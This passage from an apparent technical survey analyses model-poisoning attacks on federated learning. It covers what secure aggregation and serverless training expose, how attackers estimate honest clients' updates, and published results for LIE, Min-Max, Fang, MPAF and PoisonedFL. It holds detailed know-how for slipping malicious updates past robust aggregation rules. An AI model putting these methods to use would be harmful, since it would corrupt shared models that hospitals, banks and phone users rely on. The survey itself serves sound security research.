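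*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes the purpose of secure aggregation as hiding individual updates from both the server and other clients. Clients would not normally receive each other's updates anyway, so the protocol mainly limits what an insider at the server, or someone who has broken into it, can see. Such an attacker may still see totals for parts of a round. The protocol's overhead grows with the square of the number of clients, so Google's system applies it to separate groups, then adds up the group totals without it. An insider who also controls some of the clients in a group can subtract their updates from the group's total.

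Secure aggregation does not stop a malicious client from calculating the other clients' average, because the client still receives the next global model. It may even make the calculation more reliable. Secure aggregation rules out Krum and the median, so the server will probably use plain averaging, which lets the client calculate the others' average exactly by subtracting its own contribution.

*Secure Aggregation with an Oblivious Server* (2023) proposes a version in which the server only passes messages along and the clients compute the total themselves. This protects the clients better against the server, but a malicious client gets the total directly instead of having to work it out from two models.

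Secure aggregation is probably less rare than the list by Chen and colleagues suggests. They report that more than half of the industrial platforms do not use it, and five of the nine do not list it. However, three of those five list homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, or multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result without revealing their inputs. *CQSA* (2026) names both as ways to build secure aggregation. The other two platforms are simulators for research. Even when a platform offers a feature, its users may not turn it on.

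### Training without a server

Some forms of collaborative learning have no server, and participants send their models or updates directly to one another. If everyone sends an update to everyone else, each participant sees all the individual updates, so an attacker has full knowledge just by taking part. If participants exchange updates only with a few neighbours, each sees only those neighbours' updates. A bank connected to 4 of the other 19 members of a network would see about a fifth of the others' updates.

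Robust aggregation makes this exposure hard to avoid when there is no server, because each participant has to run Krum or a median itself and so must read the updates it receives. A malicious participant can then wait for its neighbours' updates before choosing its own, unless the protocol requires everyone to commit to an update before seeing any others.

Some ways of averaging without a server reveal less. In a ring all-reduce, a standard method for averaging across many machines, each of the n machines divides its update into n pieces. A running total for each piece travels around the ring, and each machine adds its own values before passing the total on. So a machine sees one piece of its neighbour's update unmixed with other machines' values, and for the other pieces it sees only totals over several machines.

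For one piece, however, each machine adds its values last, after seeing everyone else's total for that piece. In the five-client example, the attacker would receive 4.4 and could add −54.4 instead of 0.6, making the average exactly −10. This is the attack that Blanchard and colleagues described. It requires the sum of the other clients' values, which this method of averaging gives the attacker before it contributes.

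### Waiting for the slowest client

When a server coordinates the training, an attacker who can intercept updates still has to upload its own before the round closes. Chen and colleagues therefore regard attacks that require the benign updates as impractical. The attacker cannot finish its update until the slowest of the clients it depends on has finished, and by then it may be too late to upload it.

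Waiting for the other participants' updates is a serious problem for an attacker in a system like Google's. Suppose the server wants 300 updates and invites 390 phones, of which 30 drop out. The server can discard up to 60 of the remaining 360 as too slow, and an attacker that waits for all the others will almost certainly be among them. Rounds in the training of Google's keyboard model lasted only two to three minutes, which leaves little time to search for the most damaging update.

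However, the attacker does not need every update. If fast phones send much the same updates as slow ones, the first 200 would give it a good estimate of the average and spread, and it could then submit its own update before the server had its 300. The objection also does not apply to an attacker that relies on its own clients' clean updates or on the previous round's average, since neither requires waiting. In a consortium of twenty banks, where the server may wait for every member, the attacker could safely reply last, but obtaining the other banks' updates would be harder than timing its reply.

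## How an attacker estimates updates it cannot see

An attacker can estimate the updates honest clients are about to send by using its own clients' clean updates as samples. A model it trains on unaltered data for this purpose is called a surrogate model.

### Training the surrogates

In each round, the attacker takes three steps:

1. Each malicious client trains the current global model on its own clean data to produce a clean update.
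2. The clients pool their clean updates, and the attacker computes the mean and standard deviation of each parameter.
3. The attacker designs a malicious update from these figures, and the clients send it in place of their clean updates.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use this method for both of their attackers that lack the benign updates. They replace the average of all the benign updates in the full-knowledge attack with the average of the clean updates, and change nothing else. In their experiments with 20% of clients malicious, the attacker gets 10 clean updates per round on CIFAR10 (60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes) and 20 on MNIST (handwritten digits).

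Different attacks require different estimates. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) says that LIE uses statistics for each parameter, Min-Max uses distances between updates, and an attack known as IPM reverses the estimated benign update. In the attacks that Fang and colleagues describe in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, the attacker needs to know whether each parameter would rise or fall without the attack. Their partial-knowledge attacker assumes that a parameter will rise if its average over the clean models is above its current value.

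This guess is most reliable for the parameters that matter most. Suppose honest updates to a parameter follow a normal distribution and the attacker has 20 clean updates. If the parameter's average change is half a standard deviation, the attacker gets the direction wrong about 1% of the time. If the average change is a tenth of a standard deviation, the attacker is wrong about a third of the time, but the error matters less because the parameter is barely changing.

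Researchers disagree about what to call this kind of attacker. *FLAegis* (2025) assumes that malicious clients may see one another's updates but not those of benign clients, and calls this white-box knowledge, whereas the same attacker is black-box under Yan and colleagues' definition.

### How far off the average is

Suppose the data are IID, and each of the model's d parameters varies independently between honest updates with standard deviation s. The attacker has m clean updates. Averaging them leaves an error of about s/√m in each parameter. The squared errors add up over the d parameters, so

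error of the estimated mean ≈ s · √(d/m)

Two honest updates both vary, so the variance of their difference is 2s² in each parameter, and

distance between two honest updates ≈ s · √(2d)

The estimate's error divided by the natural difference between clients is 1/√(2m), which is about 0.35 for four clean updates and 0.16 for 20. Both s and d cancel, so a larger model does not increase this ratio.

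The table uses a model with a million parameters and a standard deviation of 0.001, so a typical honest update is at a distance of 1 from the true mean and 1.41 from another honest update.

| Clean updates | Error of the estimated mean | Distance from the estimate to an outsider's honest update | Room for a harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
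| True mean known | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column shows how far the attacker can move from its estimate before it is as far from the outsiders' updates as they are from one another, a distance of 1.41. This assumes that the harmful direction is unrelated to the random errors, which makes the two almost perpendicular, so the squares of the distances add. With four clean updates, the estimate is 1.12 from each outsider's update and the attacker can move 0.87, because 1.12² + 0.87² ≈ 2 ≈ 1.41².

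A rough estimate is therefore often good enough. With only four clean updates, the attacker's estimate is nearer the true mean than a typical honest update is, so a server that compares distances has no reason to reject it. The attacker has 13% less room for harm than if it knew the mean exactly, and with 20 clean updates only 3% less. (The honest clients' actual average in a round also varies. With 80 honest clients, an estimate from 20 others is typically 0.25 from that average, rather than 0.22.)

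An attacker that tests a malicious update only against its own clean updates will overestimate how far the malicious update can deviate. The mean of four clean updates is at a distance of 0.87 from each of them but 1.12 from another participant's clean update. If the attacker moves the malicious update away from that mean until it is 1.41 from its own four, it will be 1.58 from the other participants' updates, about 12% too far. With 20 clean updates, it will be only about 2.5% too far.

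A client working alone is in the first row of the table. *XFED* (2026) studies compromised clients that do not communicate, and notes that an effective attack is particularly difficult because each client lacks a broader sample. With IID data, a lone client could improve its estimate by training several times, on different examples each time. In one of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's CIFAR10 experiments, each client has 1,000 images and computes an update from 250 of them, so one client could produce four clean updates from separate images. In their experiments on FEMNIST, a set of characters handwritten by 3,400 people, each client uses all its data for every update, so training again from the same model would yield nothing new.

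### Estimating the spread and the extremes

The attacker also needs to know how much honest updates vary. If a parameter's values follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from 20 clean updates is typically off by about 16%, and one estimated from four clean updates is off by about 40%.

The largest and smallest honest values are harder to estimate because the attacker has probably not seen them. If it controls 20 of 100 clients with IID data, its own clients have a one in five chance of including the highest value of a given parameter. If the values are normally distributed, the highest of its 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, while the highest of the other 80 is about 2.43 above it.

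The attack by Fang and colleagues on the trimmed mean uses values just beyond the honest extreme, because values far beyond it would be easy to detect. Their partial-knowledge attacker cannot see that extreme, so it picks values three to four estimated standard deviations from the mean. With 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, Fang and colleagues put the chance that such a value exceeds all the honest ones at between 0.898 and 0.998.

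These odds are somewhat optimistic because they do not account for the error in estimating the mean and standard deviation from 20 samples. Including that error reduces the odds to roughly 0.80 and 0.97. The odds also depend on the parameters following a normal distribution, which Fang and colleagues concede they may not. However, the attacker loses little if a malicious value falls just short of the highest honest one, because the server drops the honest value and keeps a malicious value almost as high.

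Min-Max depends on a different extreme, the largest distance between any two honest updates. An attacker that controls 20 of 100 clients can measure 190 of the 4,950 distances between their clean updates. The largest of those 190 cannot exceed the largest of all 4,950, so any error makes the attacker more cautious. The error would be tiny if a million parameters varied independently, since almost all pairs would then be about the same distance apart. In practice a few clients with unusual data may set the maximum, and an attacker that controls none of them will underestimate it.

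### When clients' data differ

With non-IID data, a client's update differs from the overall mean because the client's data differ from other clients' data and because training picks examples at random. Averaging the updates from repeated training on the same client averages out the random part but leaves the bias due to its data.

Suppose each part has a typical size of 1, and the attacker controls four clients drawn at random. If each client trains once, the error of the estimated mean is √((1 + 1)/4), or about 0.71. If each trains a hundred times, the error falls only to about 0.50. Compromising more clients would reduce the error further, but only if they were a fair sample of all clients, since forty phones from one city, for example, may all share the same bias.

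Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) show in *Fake or Compromised?* how unrepresentative a few clients' data can be. They divided CIFAR10 unevenly among 1,000 clients. The first client had no images for three of the ten classes and only one image of an aeroplane. The first three clients together still had no images for one class. An attacker with only these clients could train honestly on their data and still estimate the other clients' updates poorly.

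Non-IID data also help the attacker, however, because benign updates then vary widely, as *GShield* (2025) describes, and a malicious one is easier to hide. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that every attack tested on MNIST did more harm as the clients' data became less alike. Almost all of these attackers had no access to benign updates, which suggests that they gained more from being harder to detect than they lost from poorer estimates, at least on this easy dataset.

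### Making synthetic data from a few real clients

An attacker that has only a few real clients, or none, may have little clean data. It can use a generative model to make more data for training surrogates. Other methods use the global model itself in place of some or all of the clean data.

Mozaffari and colleagues propose a "hybrid" attacker, which compromises a few real clients and adds many fake ones. The attacker reads the compromised clients' data, receives the global model in every round and knows the aggregation rule. If public data resembled the clients' data closely enough, the attacker could use that instead and would not need to compromise any clients.

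The attacker first trains a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can then generate new images from pure noise. It does this separately for each class and divides the generated images unevenly among its fake clients to mimic the differences between real clients. In the CIFAR10 experiments, each fake client gets an average of 50 images, as many as an honest client has. In every round, the attacker picks 25 fake clients at random, trains the current global model on their images, and uses the resulting updates as its sample of honest updates.

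The table shows attack impact on CIFAR10, in percentage points, when 10% of all clients are malicious. In the three middle columns, the attacker has five compromised clients and 106 fake ones, which it fills with copies of the real images, images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), or images from the diffusion model. A GAN trains one network to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. In the last column, the attacker has 100 compromised clients and all their data.

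| Rule | Fake clients with no data | Copies | GAN | Diffusion model | 100 compromised clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 27.0 | 11.0 | 41.3 | 42.6 | 43.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 39.8 | 9.6 | 54.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.3 | 6.5 | 43.5 | 47.8 | 49.3 |
| Norm bounding (threshold 0.5) | 26.3 | 5.1 | 29.5 | 34.1 | 37.1 |

With synthetic images based on five clients' data, the attack did almost as much damage as with a hundred clients' real data. It worked even when the synthetic images were poor. With a single compromised client, the diffusion model had little data and mostly reproduced the one aeroplane image it had with added noise, yet the impact under Multi-Krum was still 35.2 points.

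Copying the real images worked badly. Mozaffari and colleagues explain that the resulting clean updates are too similar, which leaves the attacker little room to find a damaging update. This fits the error analysis above, because copies add no new samples, and an attacker that treats them as new will underestimate the spread and stay too close to the mean. The explanation is less convincing for norm bounding, where the attack scales its update to the server's threshold and does not need the spread to choose a length.

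Under three of the four rules, the attacker that copied did less harm than the attacker with no data. The attacker with no data doesn't estimate honest updates. It pushes the global model towards one with random parameters, which works against the median and trimmed mean but fails almost completely against Multi-Krum. A poor estimate can therefore be worse for the attacker than none, if it leads the attacker to limit its attack more than the rule requires.

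Synthetic data were a weaker substitute on FEMNIST, which has 62 classes and data that differ naturally between writers. When 30% of clients were malicious, the hybrid attacker had the data of 17 writers and achieved an impact of 33.3 points under the trimmed mean, compared with 47.2 for an attacker with 1,020 compromised writers. Under Multi-Krum, the impacts were 25.5 and 39.6 points, although the second varied widely between runs. When 10% of clients were malicious, the two attackers had almost the same impact under Multi-Krum, at 5.4 and 5.7 points.

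These experiments measure the damage to the global model, not the distance between synthetic and honest updates. They show that the estimates were good enough for these attacks, but not how accurate the estimates were.

### Working without any clean data

Some tasks depend on data that an attacker could not easily obtain or imitate. *Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a study that publicly invites people with a rare disease to take part. Anyone can join, but few have relevant data. The paper's attacker controls fake clients but has no data, sees no benign updates and does not know the defence. It has only the global model, from which it can read the number of classes.

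The attacker uses the global model to make images for poisoning. One version of the attack, DFA-R, adjusts an image until the global model gives every class the same probability, then gives it a class label. The other, DFA-G, trains a generator to produce images that the global model does not assign to a particular class, then labels them all as that class. Both versions then train a malicious model on the labeled images.

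These images are not meant to resemble honest clients' data, so the attacker gets no estimate of the honest mean or spread. It does have a yardstick for the length of its update, because it can measure how far the global model moved in the previous round. If w′ is the malicious model, w(t) the current global model and w(t − 1) the previous one, the attacker adds this term to the loss that it minimises in training:

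‖w′ − w(t)‖ − ‖w(t) − w(t − 1)‖

Huang and colleagues intend this to make the malicious update similar in size to recent changes in the global model. As printed, though, the formula only penalises long updates. The second length is constant during the round, so subtracting it doesn't affect which w′ gives the lowest loss. The last change in the global model would also be a cautious guide to size, since averaging cancels some of the differences between clients and usually makes the change shorter than a typical honest update.

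Even this crude control over length helped considerably in some cases. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it raised the share of DFA-R's updates that Multi-Krum accepted from 42% to 70%, and the global model's best accuracy fell from 67.5% to 52.6%. When the attacker submitted random parameters instead, Multi-Krum accepted fewer than 3% of them. Bulyan accepted only 7% of DFA-R's updates even with the penalty.

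The experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and picked 10 clients per round. The data-free attacks sometimes did more damage than Min-Max, even though Min-Max had the real benign updates. Under Multi-Krum on Fashion-MNIST, Min-Max reduced accuracy to 67.3% and DFA-R reduced it to 52.6%. Under the median rule on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Min-Max did more damage, reducing accuracy to 43.4%, while neither data-free attack brought it below 65%. An attacker can evidently do serious harm without estimating benign updates, but how much depends heavily on the task and the aggregation rule.

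Huang and colleagues also found that their synthetic images did more harm than real ones, and concluded that an attacker often does not need to collect data. However, the attacker in that comparison gave the real images a wrong label and trained the malicious model on them, rather than using them to estimate what honest clients would send. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how useful clean data would be for making that estimate.

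### Predicting the next global model

A client that receives the global model in every round can also use past models, for example to recover the average of the other clients' updates in the previous round. Zhang and colleagues' "flexible model poisoning attack" (FMPA) instead uses earlier global models to predict the next one. The attacker does not know the aggregation rule or any benign update, but it has the clean data of the clients it controls.

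The prediction uses exponential smoothing, a standard method for forecasting a series of numbers. For each parameter, the attacker keeps two running averages, s₁ and s₂, and updates them every round:

s₁(t) = α · w(t) + (1 − α) · s₁(t − 1)

s₂(t) = α · s₁(t) + (1 − α) · s₂(t − 1)

predicted w(t + 1) = [(2 − α) · s₁(t) − s₂(t)] / (1 − α)

A larger α gives recent rounds more weight. The first average lags behind the parameter and the second lags further behind, so the gap between them shows how fast the parameter is moving. One of the paper's experiments uses α = 0.7. With that value, if a parameter has long risen by 1.0 per round, the formula predicts another rise of 1.0. If the parameter then rises by only 0.5, the formula next predicts a rise of 0.8.

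The attacker uses the predicted change in place of the honest average, but the prediction does not show how much honest updates vary. To estimate that variation, the attacker still trains its own clients on clean data and measures how far their updates are from the prediction. It then uses the largest of these distances as the limit for the malicious update.

Zhang and colleagues compared three starting points for the attack: the current global model, the average of the attacker's clean surrogate models, and the predicted model. The current model always performed poorly. The average had no advantage when there were few malicious clients, as expected if its error shrinks only with the square root of their number. The predicted model, which does not depend on that number, did consistently well.

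The paper does not report how close the predictions came to the real models, but a second version of the attack, which aims to reduce accuracy by a chosen amount, provides indirect evidence. The attacker trains a model with the accuracy it wants, then uses the prediction to work out which update would make the server arrive at that model. Under plain averaging, any error in the prediction carries over in full to the global model. When the attacker aimed for drops of 2.5, 5 and 10 points, it missed by an average of only 0.17, 0.23 and 0.43 points. Under the DnC rule, it missed the 10-point target by 3.3 points.

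The predictions must therefore have been good enough for the attacker to control the model's accuracy under averaging. They need not have been close to the true model, since many changes to a network's parameters barely affect its accuracy.

Prediction also has two disadvantages compared with training surrogates. It needs an unbroken series of global models, which a bank in a consortium would have but a phone would not. And once the attack has begun, the series includes models the attacker has damaged. Honest clients tend to repair a damaged model, which changes the direction of their updates. A surrogate trained from that model on clean data will show the change, but a forecast from past models will at first continue the old trend.

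## How much knowledge of the benign updates adds to an attack

An attacker can run most published attacks using estimates of the benign updates instead of the real ones. Researchers have measured how much the real updates add by running the same attack with and without them and comparing the damage.

### The common form of the attacks

Most of these attacks construct the malicious update as

malicious update = b + γ · p

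where b is a reference point, usually the mean of the benign updates that the attacker knows, p is a harmful direction, and γ sets how far the update moves in that direction. The attacker limits γ so that the server's rule will accept the result.

| Attack | Reference point | Harmful direction | Limit on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIE | Mean of the known benign updates | Minus each parameter's standard deviation | A number that depends on how many clients are honest and how many malicious |
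| Fang attack on Krum | Current global model | Opposite to each parameter's expected change | Krum must still pick the malicious update |
| Tailored attack | Mean of the known benign updates | Whichever of three directions does most harm in a rehearsal | The attacker's simulation of the server's rule |
| Min-Max | Mean of the known benign updates | As for the tailored attack | The largest distance between two known benign updates |

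LIE requires no search. For each parameter, the attacker computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the benign updates it has and sends μ − zσ, where z is the fixed number in the table. It does not need every benign update. In Wang and Zuccon's *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods* (2023), the colluding clients compute both μ and σ from their own clean updates.

The Fang attack comes from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. Against Krum, the attacker starts at the current global model, which amounts to an update of zero, and moves every parameter by the same amount λ against the direction it would change without the attack. It sets λ to an upper bound and halves it until Krum would pick the resulting model. The other malicious clients send near-copies, which improve the malicious update's score by giving it close neighbours.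 Fang and colleagues found that starting from the model Krum would have picked without an attack worked less well. An attacker without the honest clients' models instead runs Krum on its own clean models and the malicious one, and adds copies of the malicious one if Krum never picks it.

Halving is a crude search. If Krum rejects λ = 1 and accepts 0.5, the attacker never tries 0.9. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who designed the tailored attack and Min-Max, keep adjusting γ up and down in ever smaller steps until it settles near the largest acceptable value. (They describe the Fang attack as starting from the benign mean, so the version in their experiments may differ from the original.)

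They also found that an attack's impact depends heavily on the harmful direction. Their three candidates are the reverse of the benign mean, the reverse of its signs (with the same step size for every parameter), and the negative of each parameter's standard deviation. On CIFAR10 under Multi-Krum, the standard-deviation direction had an impact of 36.8 points, compared with 14.2 for the reversed mean and 16.3 for the reversed signs. On MNIST under Krum, the reversed signs had an impact of 24.1 points, while the reversed mean raised the model's accuracy by 4.7 points.

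An attacker can choose the direction without seeing any honest client's update. On MNIST, an attacker with 20 compromised clients simulates a small project of 20 honest and 4 malicious clients, tries each direction and keeps the one that does the most harm. That direction also did the most harm in the real training.

### Min-Max with a single parameter

Suppose four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 for a single parameter, and two compromised clients have clean updates of 1.0 and 1.2. Without an attack, the plain average of all six is 1.1, which the attacker wants to lower.

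With full knowledge, the attacker sees that the benign updates differ from each other by at most 0.6. Min-Max therefore requires a malicious update to be within 0.6 of every benign one. The highest benign update is 1.4, so the attacker can go as low as 0.8. If both compromised clients send 0.8, the average falls to (4.4 + 1.6) / 6 = 1.0.

An attacker that has only its own two clean updates correctly estimates the mean as 1.1, but those updates differ by only 0.2. The lowest value it will send is therefore 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, and the average falls to (4.4 + 2.0) / 6 ≈ 1.067. It moves the average a third as far as the full-knowledge attacker does, entirely because it underestimates the spread.

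This gap usually narrows when the model has many parameters. Two updates can easily have similar values for one parameter, but the distance between them combines the differences in all their parameters, so unusually small and unusually large differences tend to cancel out. If a million parameters vary independently with standard deviation s, two benign updates are about 1,414s apart, and this distance typically varies by only about s, or 0.07%, from pair to pair. An attacker can then measure the spread accurately from just two benign updates.

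The attacker may even overshoot slightly, for the reason given in the previous section. With ten clean updates from a group of 50 clients, an attacker using Min-Max can move about 4% farther than with all 50. However, real parameters do not vary independently, and a few clients with unusual data may set the largest distance.

### Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's comparison

*Manipulating the Byzantine* has the most extensive comparison. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr ran each attack with and without access to the honest clients' updates. The table shows the impact of their tailored attack in percentage points, first with those updates and then with only the compromised clients' clean updates. In both cases, the attacker knows the aggregation rule and controls 20% of the clients. AlexNet and VGG11 are image-recognition networks, and Purchase is a set of shopping records in 100 classes.

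| Task | Krum | Multi-Krum | Bulyan | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, AlexNet | 43.6 / 43.1 | 36.8 / 35.3 | 45.6 / 34.6 | 45.8 / 45.0 | 40.9 / 39.1 |
| CIFAR10, VGG11 | 49.1 / 32.2 | 32.5 / 32.3 | 53.0 / 43.8 | 37.2 / 36.8 | 34.5 / 30.9 |
| Purchase | 61.3 / 60.8 | 21.4 / 18.2 | 28.7 / 28.4 | 23.4 / 22.2 | 11.0 / 14.1 |
| MNIST | 33.9 / 24.1 | 18.6 / 15.6 | 7.5 / 8.2 | 11.0 / 10.6 | 4.4 / 4.1 |
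| FEMNIST | 30.0 / 2.9 | 78.8 / 57.1 | 41.0 / 40.5 | 24.3 / 20.1 | 30.2 / 18.2 |

(The paper's text sometimes disagrees with its table of results, for example giving 39.2 instead of 33.9 for Krum on MNIST. The figures here are from the table.)

In most cases, knowing the benign updates added little to the attack. The median gain across the 25 comparisons was 1.5 points, and in two of them the attacker did slightly better without the updates. The average gain was about 5 points, most of which came from seven comparisons with gains of more than 9 points.

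Three of the seven large gains were under Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that Krum uses a single update, so an attacker that knows all the benign ones can tune its own precisely. Precision also matters because Krum picks a benign update if the malicious one is slightly too far out, and the attack then achieves nothing that round. The other rules combine several updates, including benign ones whose influence even a full-knowledge attacker cannot remove.

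Knowing the benign updates made almost no difference against Krum on Purchase or on CIFAR10 with AlexNet, probably because the attack did all the damage it could without them. AlexNet's accuracy under Krum was 53.5% without an attack, and both attackers reduced it to about 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes. When the server picked only 10 of the 50 clients per round, neither attacker reduced accuracy that far, and the difference between them was large. The attack lowered accuracy by 34.0 points with the benign updates and by 15.8 without them. Having fewer compromised clients in each round may also have made the attacker's estimates worse. But averaged over both CIFAR10 networks and all five rules, the gain from knowing the benign updates rose only from 4.6 points to 5.5 when the server picked fewer clients.

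Three of the large gains, including one of those under Krum, were on FEMNIST, the only one of these datasets with non-IID data. The attacker's own clients are a less reliable guide to the benign updates there, because each holds one person's handwriting.

Some of the gaps reflect the choice of attack more than the value of the updates. On FEMNIST under Multi-Krum, the tailored attack's impact fell from 78.8 to 57.1 points without the honest updates, but Min-Max had an impact of 79.5 either way, so an attacker without the updates could have used Min-Max. If each attacker uses whichever of the five attacks in the experiments did the most damage, the honest updates add more than 5 points in only five of the 25 cases, three of them under Krum. This slightly overstates both attackers' impact, since neither would know in advance which attack would work best, though they could test the attacks beforehand.

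Knowing the aggregation rule can help an attacker much more than knowing the benign updates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also tested adaptive federated averaging, which discards updates that point in unusual directions. The table gives the greatest impact of any attack on CIFAR10 for each combination of knowledge.

| Rule and network | Neither | Honest updates only | Rule only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
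| Adaptive federated averaging, AlexNet | 22.2 | 31.5 | 46.8 | 47.0 |
| Krum, VGG11 | 25.9 | 28.7 | 32.2 | 49.1 |

Under adaptive federated averaging, an attacker that knew the aggregation rule gained almost nothing from also knowing the benign updates. Under Krum, knowing either the rule or the updates helped only a little, but knowing both nearly doubled the attack's impact, because the attacker could test its malicious update against the actual rule and updates.

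### When less knowledge did more damage

Knowing the benign updates did not make Min-Max more damaging overall. Across the same tasks and rules, the attack did more damage in 12 cases when the attacker knew them, less in 12, and the same in one. The largest drop was on Purchase under the trimmed mean, where its impact was 26.8 points without this knowledge and 16.9 with it.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute such reversals to chance. They trained a new model for each measurement, with different starting parameters and a different division of the data among clients, and averaged only three runs. If chance can produce a difference of 9.9 points, most of the tailored attack's gains are too small to be reliable individually.

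Chance may not fully explain the results. Under Bulyan, Min-Max did better without knowledge of the honest updates on four of the five tasks, by up to 8.5 points. The tendency to overshoot would also favour the attacker without this knowledge, but a perturbation a few per cent longer seems unlikely to make so much difference.

LIE benefited more consistently from knowledge of the honest updates, which increased its impact in 23 of the 25 cases, but only by 2.2 points on average. Both attacks rely on a mean and a measure of spread, which an attacker can estimate fairly well from its own clients. LIE's perturbations were also often too small for a better estimate to matter. On Purchase under Krum, LIE raised the model's accuracy by about 16 points with the honest updates and 18 without, apparently because the small perturbations acted as helpful noise in training.

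### Results for the Fang attack

Fang and colleagues measured the global model's error rate and averaged each result over 50 trials, so small differences are less likely to be due to chance. They used 100 clients, 20 of them compromised. The table gives error rates in per cent, with full knowledge first and partial knowledge second. CH-MNIST contains images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer, and the breast cancer data are measurements of cell nuclei.

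| Task | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 80 / 72 | 52 / 23 | 29 / 19 |
| MNIST, neural network | 77 / 75 | 23 / 14 | 32 / 28 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91 / 90 | 28 / 26 | 29 / 21 |
| CH-MNIST | 81 / 73 | 69 / 69 | 63 / 57 |
| Breast cancer | 17 / 17 | 15 / 14 | 18 / 17 |

Full knowledge of the benign updates never reduced the damage here. It added a median of 4 points, but 29 points for logistic regression under the trimmed mean.

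The gap under the trimmed mean probably comes from wrong guesses about which way honest training would move each parameter. The attack pushes each parameter in the opposite direction to the guess, so after a wrong guess it pushes the parameter the same way as honest training. With the neural network on MNIST, the partial-knowledge attacker guessed right for 76% of the parameters on average. With only 50 clients, and so half as many compromised ones, it guessed right for 72%.

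How much an attacker appears to gain from knowing the honest updates also depends on which model the operator keeps. For the neural network trained on MNIST with median aggregation, the final model had an error rate of 32% when the attacker had full knowledge and 28% when the attacker had partial knowledge. When Fang and colleagues instead kept the best model from any round, the error rate was still 32% with full knowledge but only 11% with partial knowledge, evidently because the partial-knowledge attack had left at least one good model. Keeping the best model instead of the final one therefore widened the gap between the same two attacks from 4 percentage points to 21.

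### When the attacker controls more clients

An attacker with more clients has more clean updates of its own, so it should gain less from seeing the other clients' updates. Wang and Zuccon found this pattern in experiments on search engines. Only ten clients train a shared model that ranks documents, using simulated clicks on search results instead of labelled examples. They compare this small group to hospitals searching patient records.

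Wang and Zuccon ran the Fang attack with one to four malicious clients out of ten. Under Krum, on a dataset of 10,000 search queries, the attack did more harm with full knowledge than with partial knowledge when one or two clients were malicious. With three or four, the gap shrank, and they describe partial knowledge as just as effective. They conclude that three or four clean updates give the attacker enough information to do serious damage without being filtered out.

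Adding malicious clients improves the attacker's estimates, but it also adds near-copies of the malicious update, which make Krum more likely to pick it. With four malicious clients among ten, Krum may pick it even if the attacker has estimated the honest updates poorly. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

Other evidence suggests that a few clean updates can sometimes be enough even when the attacker controls a small share of the clients. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that, on CIFAR10 under Krum, a partial-knowledge attacker with 5% of the clients (two or three out of 50) could reduce the model to random guessing.

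### Attacks that use no honest client's updates

Some attackers see neither the honest clients' updates nor any of their data, and so work from the global model alone. In 2022, Cao and Gong proposed MPAF for an attacker with fake clients. The attacker picks a model w* with random parameters, and in every round each fake client sends

γ · (w* − w)

where w is the current global model and γ is large. This pulls the global model towards one that has learned nothing.

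In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) tested MPAF with 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, of which the server picked a tenth per round. Under norm bounding, MPAF raised the error rate from 2.3% to 31.0% on MNIST and from 35.0% to 90.0% on CIFAR10. Norm bounding shortens MPAF's huge updates without changing their direction. Under Multi-Krum, which can discard those updates, the error rate on MNIST rose only from 2.1% to 2.8%.

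Xie and colleagues argue that the malicious updates in earlier attacks cancel out from one round to the next. They measured how often the malicious update to a parameter changed sign between rounds. For MPAF, the figure was always above 35%. For the Fang attack, which in this test had access to all the honest clients' models, it was about 10% in roughly the first 1,000 rounds, when the model's error rate was high. The figure later rose above 40%, and the model recovered. A likely reason is that honest updates have no steady direction late in training, so an attack that always opposes them also keeps changing direction.

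Their own attack, PoisonedFL, avoids this by choosing a random sign, +1 or −1, for each parameter at the start of training and keeping it throughout. The malicious update to parameter j is

c · L · vⱼ · sⱼ

where sⱼ is the fixed sign, L is the length of the last change in the global model, vⱼ is the parameter's share of the update's size, and c is an adjustable multiplier. A model moved far enough in almost any random direction stops working, so the attacker does not need to find a particularly harmful one.

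The attacker chooses the vⱼ by taking the last change in the global model, subtracting its own previous update rescaled to the same length, and using the sizes of what remains. This is a rough version of the subtraction that lets a client recover the other clients' average. The attacker therefore estimates something about the honest updates without seeing any of them. The attack worked less well when Xie and colleagues gave every parameter an equal share instead.

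The multiplier c starts at 8, and the attacker lowers it if the server seems to be discarding the malicious updates. To check, the attacker compares the current global model with the one from about 50 rounds earlier and counts how many parameters have moved in its chosen direction. With a million parameters, chance would produce about 500,000 matches. If the count exceeds roughly 501,200, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, the attacker concludes that some of the poison is getting through and leaves c unchanged. Otherwise it multiplies c by 0.7, but never lets it fall below 0.5.

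The better-informed attacks did less damage in most of these experiments. Xie and colleagues gave the Fang attack, LIE and Min-Max every honest client's update, and also told the Fang attacker which rule the server used. On MNIST under the trimmed mean, the Fang attack and Min-Max each produced an error rate of 5.7%, while PoisonedFL produced 88.7%. Across five datasets and eight defences, PoisonedFL did more damage than every other attack in 32 of 40 cases. In another six, PoisonedFL and at least one other attack reduced the model to roughly random guessing or worse. In one of the remaining two, Purchase under the trimmed mean, the Fang attack produced an error rate of 70.0% and PoisonedFL 53.9%.

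### A client working alone

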